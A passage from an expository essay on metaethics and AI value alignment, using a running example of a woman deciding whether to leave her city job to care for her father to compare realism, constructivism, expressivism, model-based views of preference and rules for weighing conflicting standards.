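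Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule that a system may influence someone only if every possible version of that person would rate the result at least as highly as what would happen if the system did nothing. Ana today would rate moving to the village lower than staying in the city, so her adviser should leave her where she is. But if she had already lived in the village for five years, the same rule would stop him from moving her back to the city, which she would then rate at 2. The rule favours whatever would happen without the adviser, and Carroll and colleagues accept that it will often permit nothing else.

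They also point out that the same ratings would fit a different story about Bob, in which the influence seems desirable. For example, the system might persuade him to take up exercise, which he hates at first and later loves. We therefore can't tell from the pattern of ratings alone whether the change was an improvement.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes several limits on how an AI system may change people. Under one of them, reflective endorsement, the system may follow a policy only if the person's dissatisfaction with what has happened, judged by her preferences at a final time, stays below a set level. She counts as dissatisfied if she would have preferred some readily available alternative. Ana would meet this condition whether she stayed or went, and so would the converted Bob.

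Kanwal and Tran therefore add other conditions. A system must not increase errors in the factual beliefs that shape someone's preferences, which would rule out turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. It also must not move that person's preferences too far or too fast from what they would have been under a baseline policy. If staying is Ana's baseline, five years in the village would lower her rating of staying from 6 to 2 and raise her rating of going from 4 to 9, a total difference of 9 points. Kanwal and Tran offer a framework and leave open how large a difference is too large, how to choose the baseline, and how to measure dissatisfaction. The choice of T also matters, because after one winter of broken nights Ana might regret a move that she would endorse after five years.

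They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, since leaving those preferences alone can preserve the harm. The choice of baseline matters even if Ana's tastes have no such origin. Her years in the office have shaped what she enjoys, just as five years in the bakery would. If the adviser counts only the village as an influence on her, he favours the city simply because she already lives there.

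## What "actually good" can mean when the standards disagree

Ana's fifteen years of refusals favour the city. Her calm judgement, the villagers and her future self favour the village, and the evidence about what she would enjoy is mixed. It is natural to ask which of these verdicts is correct, as if the plan were actually good or bad and each standard were a more or less reliable way to find out. One argument suggests that there is nothing further to find out:

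1. Anyone who calls a plan good or bad applies a standard.
2. Every standard comes from some standpoint.
3. No standpoint has authority except by a further standard that someone holds.

If all three claims are true, a plan that someone approves of can be "actually bad" only in the sense that it is bad by a standard we have reason, in our own judgment, to put above that approval.

Anyone who judges a plan is almost certainly applying a standard, though they may not be able to state it. A nurse may be sure that a treatment is wrong for a patient without knowing why. But if she would judge the same treatment differently for an identical patient, we would suspect that her judgment reflected her mood rather than a standard.

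The phrase "by our own lights" doesn't specify whose standards matter. A colleague who judges Ana's plan only by his own standard may have good reason to refuse to lend her money, but he hasn't shown that she has made a mistake.

The argument is also about what could make a judgement correct, not what people have in mind when they make it. A villager who says it would be bad to leave Ana's father alone is thinking about him rather than about standards.

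### Truths that don't depend on anyone

Robust realists think some standards don't come from any standpoint. *Deliberative indispensability and epistemic justification* explains that the philosopher David Enoch believes in ethical facts that are independent of psychology and irreducibly normative. These are facts about what people have reason to do, and they can't be restated as facts about something else, such as what people want. If he is right, Ana's plan could be bad even if everyone approved of it, including every improved version of Ana.

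Derek Parfit argued for such truths with a well-known example. He imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. This man would schedule an operation without anaesthetic for next Tuesday to avoid a mild headache on Wednesday, even though he knows how much the operation will hurt. Parfit thought it obvious that the man has a reason to avoid the agony, whatever he now wants. The philosopher Sharon Street disagrees, arguing that someone who really had these attitudes, and held them consistently, need not be making a mistake.

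Enoch's *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011) offers two arguments for realism. One is that people can't deliberate without it. When Ana thinks about the village, she is trying to find the right answer, not just waiting to see which option she picks, and this seems to assume that there is a right answer. Enoch compares normative truths to entities such as electrons, which we are justified in believing in because we need them to explain things. Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, rejects the analogy. One apparent difference is that electrons help to explain an experiment whatever the experimenter believes, whereas Ana could presumably deliberate in the same way if she merely believed there was a right answer. She could also be looking for the answer that best fits her own values, and she could get that wrong even if no normative truth were independent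 of psychology.

Enoch's other argument is about disagreement. If one friend wants to play tennis and the other wants to see a film, it seems fair to compromise or toss a coin. But if one of them wants to watch a dogfight, the other shouldn't agree to toss a coin. Enoch thinks this difference is hard to explain if moral views are only preferences. An opponent could reply that the friend who hates dogfights also disapproves of compromising about them, and that this is enough to explain why he refuses.

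Realists also have to explain how people could know such truths. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, describe someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then discovers that somebody gave him a pill to make him believe it. The belief could still be true, but he no longer has any reason to hold it. Street argues that natural selection has affected our values in a similar way. It favoured attitudes that helped our ancestors reproduce, and there is no reason to think that knowing independent truths about value would have helped.

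A realist can answer that pain really is bad and that natural selection made us dislike it, so at least in this case selection led us to the truth. But this answer uses one of our values to check whether we can trust our values. Some philosophers reply that the pill argument proves too much, because it would also undermine many other beliefs. This is a serious reply, since we also have to rely on our senses to check whether they are reliable.

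Even if there are independent truths, Ana might not have to follow them. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that knowing what we ought to do, understood as knowing a fact, doesn't settle what to do. Suppose Ana could read a book of all the normative truths, including that she ought to stay in the city. She could believe every word and still wonder whether to follow it. A realist may reply that she hasn't understood the word "ought", because accepting that she ought to stay means accepting that the question of what to do is settled. But then the book has authority over her only because she accepts it in that way, which is close to the conclusion of the standpoint argument.

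Realism also doesn't favour either of Ana's options. One realist may believe that children ought to care for their parents, and another that adults ought to live as they choose. Both would have to defend these views with considerations like those Ana has already weighed.

### Being wrong by one's own values

Constructivists think there are truths about value, but that these truths depend on people's practical standpoints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* describes them as constituted by what agents would agree to under specified conditions. Street's version requires only one person's standpoint. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, explains that for Street, a fact gives someone a reason if the judgement that it does so "withstands scrutiny" from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons. Street can therefore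 accept all three steps of the standpoint argument and still say that people make mistakes about value.

Street gives an example of two simple creatures, one that values only its own survival and one that values only its own death. Neither value is mistaken, because neither creature has another value to judge it by. If both find a plant that is poisonous, the first has a reason not to eat it and the second has a reason to eat it, even if neither knows about the poison. Each could be wrong about what it has reason to do if it misjudges the plant.

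A person with many values can make a mistake without getting any facts wrong. Street describes Alex, who enjoys smoking and gives little weight to his future health. He also thinks he has strong reasons to complete certain projects in his seventies, which he can do only if he stays healthy. By the standards those projects set, he underestimates how much his health matters. Alex may know exactly what cigarettes will do to him, so his mistake is evaluative. Ana would make the same kind of mistake if she gave her father's care so much weight only because she thought children owe their parents everything, an idea she rejects in every other case.

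Street needs some rules to determine which judgements count against others, but she can't appeal to independent truths about how people should reason. She answers that some rules are part of what it is to judge at all. Suppose a man says that he absolutely must be home by midnight, knows that only the last train will get him there, and sees no reason whatsoever to catch it. In Street's view, he never really judged that he must get home, rather than judging it and then breaking a rule of good judgement.

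Greif doubts that such rules are enough to settle conflicts between values. If Alex starts from his health, he should give up smoking, but if he starts from his enjoyment of smoking, he should care less about his health. Street would start from a person's strongest values, because those are most fully the person's own. Greif objects that someone who starts from a weaker value is still judging, even if badly, so Street can't defend this rule as part of what judging is. It is also unclear how the rule applies when one strong value conflicts with several weaker ones.

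Suppose Alex hears all this, says "To hell with it!" and carries on smoking. He may be undervaluing his health, or he may have stopped caring about his seventies, in which case he is no longer making a mistake. Greif argues that Street's theory can't distinguish these cases. If values are abstractions, other evidence might help to distinguish them. If Alex is still saving for a workshop that he plans to open at seventy, a model in which he has stopped caring about old age will predict his behavior badly, whatever he says in one defiant moment. In some cases, though, both descriptions would fit about equally well, and there might be no fact about whether he had changed his mind or made a mistake.

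Greif also asks whether people can be right to regret what they used to be. A man might join the Ku Klux Klan with no false beliefs about anyone and no values that count against joining, then feel ashamed of it years later. On Street's view, he had no reason at the time not to join, so Greif concludes that he can't be right to think he shouldn't have. Similarly, on this view, a Caligula whose coherent aim was to make others suffer would have most reason to torture them.

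Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard try to avoid this result by denying that authority depends on what people happen to value. They think that anyone who acts for reasons, including Caligula, is already committed to certain moral principles. Street thinks that acting for reasons commits people to very little, and accepts that someone with very different values would have very different reasons. We would still have our own reasons to stop Caligula. But many people will feel, as they do about the slave-holding town, that he is also wrong in a way that doesn't depend on his values or ours.

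### "I might be wrong"

Expressivists can condemn Caligula without first finding a mistake in his reasoning. They think calling an action wrong expresses an attitude towards it, such as disapproval, rather than describing a fact. Allan Gibbard, for instance, holds that thinking about what one ought to do is thinking about what to do. On this view, the former Klansman's regret expresses what he now thinks of his past actions, regardless of what he valued at the time.

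Parfit thought that without objective normative truths, nothing would matter. *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2016) collects responses from Gibbard, Street, Simon Blackburn and other philosophers he had criticised. R. M. Hare had already discussed a young man who read a novel and decided that nothing mattered. Hare thought the young man had pictured mattering as something that things do, and had despaired because he couldn't observe anything doing it. In Hare's view, people who say that something matters are expressing concern about it, and the young man was obviously concerned about many things.

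An attitude doesn't seem like something that can be mistaken, so expressivists need to explain what Ana is thinking when she says, "Caring for my father matters most, but I might be wrong." According to Blackburn, Ana admires qualities such as information, imagination, maturity and coherence, and knows she doesn't fully have them. Her doubt is the thought that she might change her mind if she had more of them.

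Andy Egan objected in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007) that this explanation fails for a person's deepest errors. *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism* (Bex-Priestley 2018) explains the problem using stable beliefs, which a person would never give up through any series of changes that she saw as improvements. Caligula's belief that torture is right could be stable, and we think it is false. But to think the same about one of her own beliefs, Ana would have to think both that no improvement would overturn it and that some improvement might. She therefore seems to be guaranteed against a kind of error that other people can make, which is suspiciously convenient.

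Blackburn replied in 2009 that a belief could survive every change Ana would recognise as an improvement and still be false, because she might fail to recognise some real improvements. Sebastian Köhler answered in 2015 that this doesn't meet Egan's challenge, because Blackburn still hasn't described a coherent state of mind in which Ana thinks she might be stably mistaken. For an expressivist, calling a change a real improvement expresses approval of it, so when Ana thinks about real improvements, she is thinking about the changes she approves of.

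Michael Ridge defended expressivism in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (2015). According to Bex-Priestley, Ridge replies that people can believe the sun will rise tomorrow while admitting that it might not. Ana can likewise believe that her view about her father would survive every improvement while admitting that it might not. She would contradict herself only if she were certain that it would survive, and that certainty would be arrogant whether or not she was an expressivist.

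Bex-Priestley thinks the problem remains, because Ana still can't coherently believe it is possible for one of her moral judgements to be both stable and false. He accepts this consequence but argues that it does little harm, because she can still doubt every moral judgement she makes. She only has to rule out errors that are beyond any correction she would welcome, and he thinks it is healthier not to believe she has such errors. *Gibbardian Humility* (2014) also argues that the charge of smugness is less worrying once we consider what is wrong with being smug.

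This seems right for people whose ideas of improvement are reasonably sound. But suppose a man grew up in a cult that taught him to regard obedience as wisdom, so that every change he would welcome makes him more obedient. We would say he is mistaken and trapped. He may have heard of people like this and wonder whether he is one of them. If wondering makes him trust the cult's leader less, and he is glad of it, he wasn't completely trapped. Otherwise, he has no way to discover his mistake, and on Bex-Priestley's account he can't even coherently suspect it. Expressivists can explain why the rest of us think he is wrong, but he seems to need to be able to doubt himself more than their view allows.

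### Comparing models of a person

Steiner also rejects values that exist apart from any standpoint, but he approaches the subject as an observer trying to work out what someone else wants, a perspective he calls "almost aggressively third-person" in *Goodhart: Endgame*. Since he doesn't believe in True Values, he thinks we can only compare values inferred in one way with values inferred in another.

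This might seem to imply that nobody could get Ana's values wrong. Steiner thinks a system that learns values could still behave badly in three ways, and her adviser could do all of them:

- He could model her in a way she objects to, for example by treating her refusals as her real preferences when she doesn't want people to judge her by decisions she made in a hurry.
- He could settle conflicts between models of her in a way she dislikes, for example by favouring whichever model would earn him a larger fee.
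- He could push her into a situation where it no longer makes sense to talk about her preferences, for example by giving her drugs that changed her tastes every few hours.

Steiner imagines an AI that resolves every moral deadlock by choosing whichever answer leads to more paperclips. Any single decision might be hard to fault, because the considerations on each side were evenly balanced, but people would still object to how the AI decides. Their objection is a meta-preference, and Steiner uses meta-preferences to judge models of people the way others use True Values.

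Steiner also denies that an indescribable paradise might be hidden in the strange situations where models of a person disagree wildly. He thinks we would find only that the idea of her having preferences had broken down, which is bad. Steven Byrnes pointed out that the future always differs from the past, especially if AI invents new technologies, so sometimes every option is unfamiliar. He suggested that people trust their own future preferences in such situations because they have no alternative. Steiner replied that he wouldn't trust his own evaluations of situations that someone had chosen because they made his evaluations strange. It is still hard to say how much change is too much. Ana's move to the village would also be partly unfamiliar, though obviously less disruptive than a drug that keeps changing her tastes, and Steiner gives no exact threshold.

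Using people's preferences to decide how to infer their preferences is circular. Steiner admits it: "This is self-referential. I think that's acceptable." Suppose one adviser studies what Ana does, and another studies what she says. The first sees that she often ignores her own resolutions, and concludes that she doesn't want anyone to take her words too seriously. The second hears her say she regrets many of her choices at the office, and concludes that she doesn't want anyone to take those choices too seriously. Each adviser has used his own method to find evidence that Ana prefers it.

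The usual reply to this charge is that people always have to rely on some of their beliefs to revise others. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared us to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, standing on some planks while they replace the rest. A scientist who suspects that a thermometer is faulty can learn the temperature by checking it against other thermometers, even though those could also be faulty.

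This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the circle makes learning impossible. But thermometers usually agree because the same air affects all of them. If Steiner is right, there are no True Values to make different models of Ana agree, so advisers who start with different models may never reach the same conclusion. They could show her both models and ask which she accepts. Her answer would be more behaviour for them to interpret, but if an adviser could keep his model only by explaining away everything she said about it, that would be a good reason to reject the model.

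Someone who believes in True Values might hope that a simple procedure could find out what Ana values. After all, a competitive market in which sellers have reputations will supply useful nails without anyone listing the countless building projects that make nails valuable. Steiner expects any such procedure to fail when circumstances become too different from today's. Somebody would also have to decide whether the procedure should serve Ana as she is now, Ana after reflection or Ana in five years, so the original disagreement would remain.

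### Four ways to choose a plan

The adviser may have to recommend something while the standards still disagree. Suppose he is considering four plans:

- Go and nurse: the plan that Ana has approved.
- Go and hire: she opens the bakery and lives next door to her father, but a paid carer does the nursing.
- Stay: she keeps her job, pays for a carer and visits once a month.
- Try it: she takes three months' unpaid leave to live with her father, and keeps the flat and the job.

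He gives each plan a score from 0 to 10 by each standard, using the villagers' judgement for the community:

| Plan | Behaviour | Liking | Reflection | Community | Future self | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go and nurse | 2 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 30 |
| Go and hire | 2 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 32 |
| Stay | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 27 |
| Try it | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 23 |

He could rank the standards and use lower ones only to break ties. If he puts reflection first, he will recommend that Ana go and nurse her father. This makes sense if he thinks her considered judgement should settle the matter. But it means that the smallest advantage by the standard of reflection outweighs any loss of enjoyment. The recommendation also depends on which standard comes first. If he put behaviour first, he would recommend that she stay, and if he put liking first, that she go and hire a carer.

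He could instead weight the standards. With equal weights, going and hiring a carer wins 32 to 30. If he gave behaviour more than twice the weight of each other standard, staying would win. The scores must also be on a common scale, so that a point of liking is worth as much as a point of reflection.

One argument for weighting is that he doesn't know which standard is correct, so he should weight each one by its probability of being correct. Steiner would reject this because he doesn't think there is a correct model to be uncertain about. Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach to aligning AI. In a moral parliament, each moral view has delegates in proportion to how plausible it is, and the delegates bargain and vote. A view with few delegates may then win on the issue it cares about most by conceding others.

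The adviser could also reject any plan that does very badly by any standard. If a score of 2 or less counts as very bad, both plans for going fail because of her past behaviour. Of the two plans that remain, staying has the higher total. This rule fits Steiner's caution about situations that score highly under one model of a person but not under others. But the result depends heavily on where the adviser draws the line. If a score of 3 also counted as very bad, he would have to reject all four plans.

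Finally, he could prefer a plan that Ana can reverse. If she goes for good, she probably won't get her flat and job back. Staying looks easier to undo, but her father might die before she changes her mind. Going for three months as a trial keeps more of her options open, so this rule favours it. None of the other rules would select it with these scores. It isn't best by any single standard, and no set of weights gives it the highest total. Its advantage, which the scores don't include, is that Ana might learn something before she commits.

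Requiring every choice to be reversible has drawbacks too. A person who did so would never have children. Steiner makes a similar point about proposals to stop AI systems from having large effects. These proposals help keep the world in a state where our preferences still make sense, but they do little about harms that can occur within that state, and they may prevent large changes that we want.

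The best rule may depend on who the result affects. Dale and Saad suggest there may be nothing wrong with aligning a personal assistant with its user's preferences if it can significantly affect only that user, but that a system able to shape humanity's whole future shouldn't depend on one person's preferences. An adviser with one client has more reason to put her considered judgement first than a government redesigning care for millions of old people. The government has more reason to avoid results that some of them would find terrible, and to make changes it can undo.

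Choosing a rule also requires a standard, so the adviser could ask Ana which rule she accepts. She might say that her own considered judgement should decide, and then he would have no objection to her plan. But she might also believe that nobody should sell their home while a parent is ill if they could first live with that parent for a few months. If she still believed this after seeing that it applied to her, she would have a reason, by her own standards, to put reversibility above her approval of the plan. The plan would then be a mistake, even though she understood it and every prediction in it was correct.
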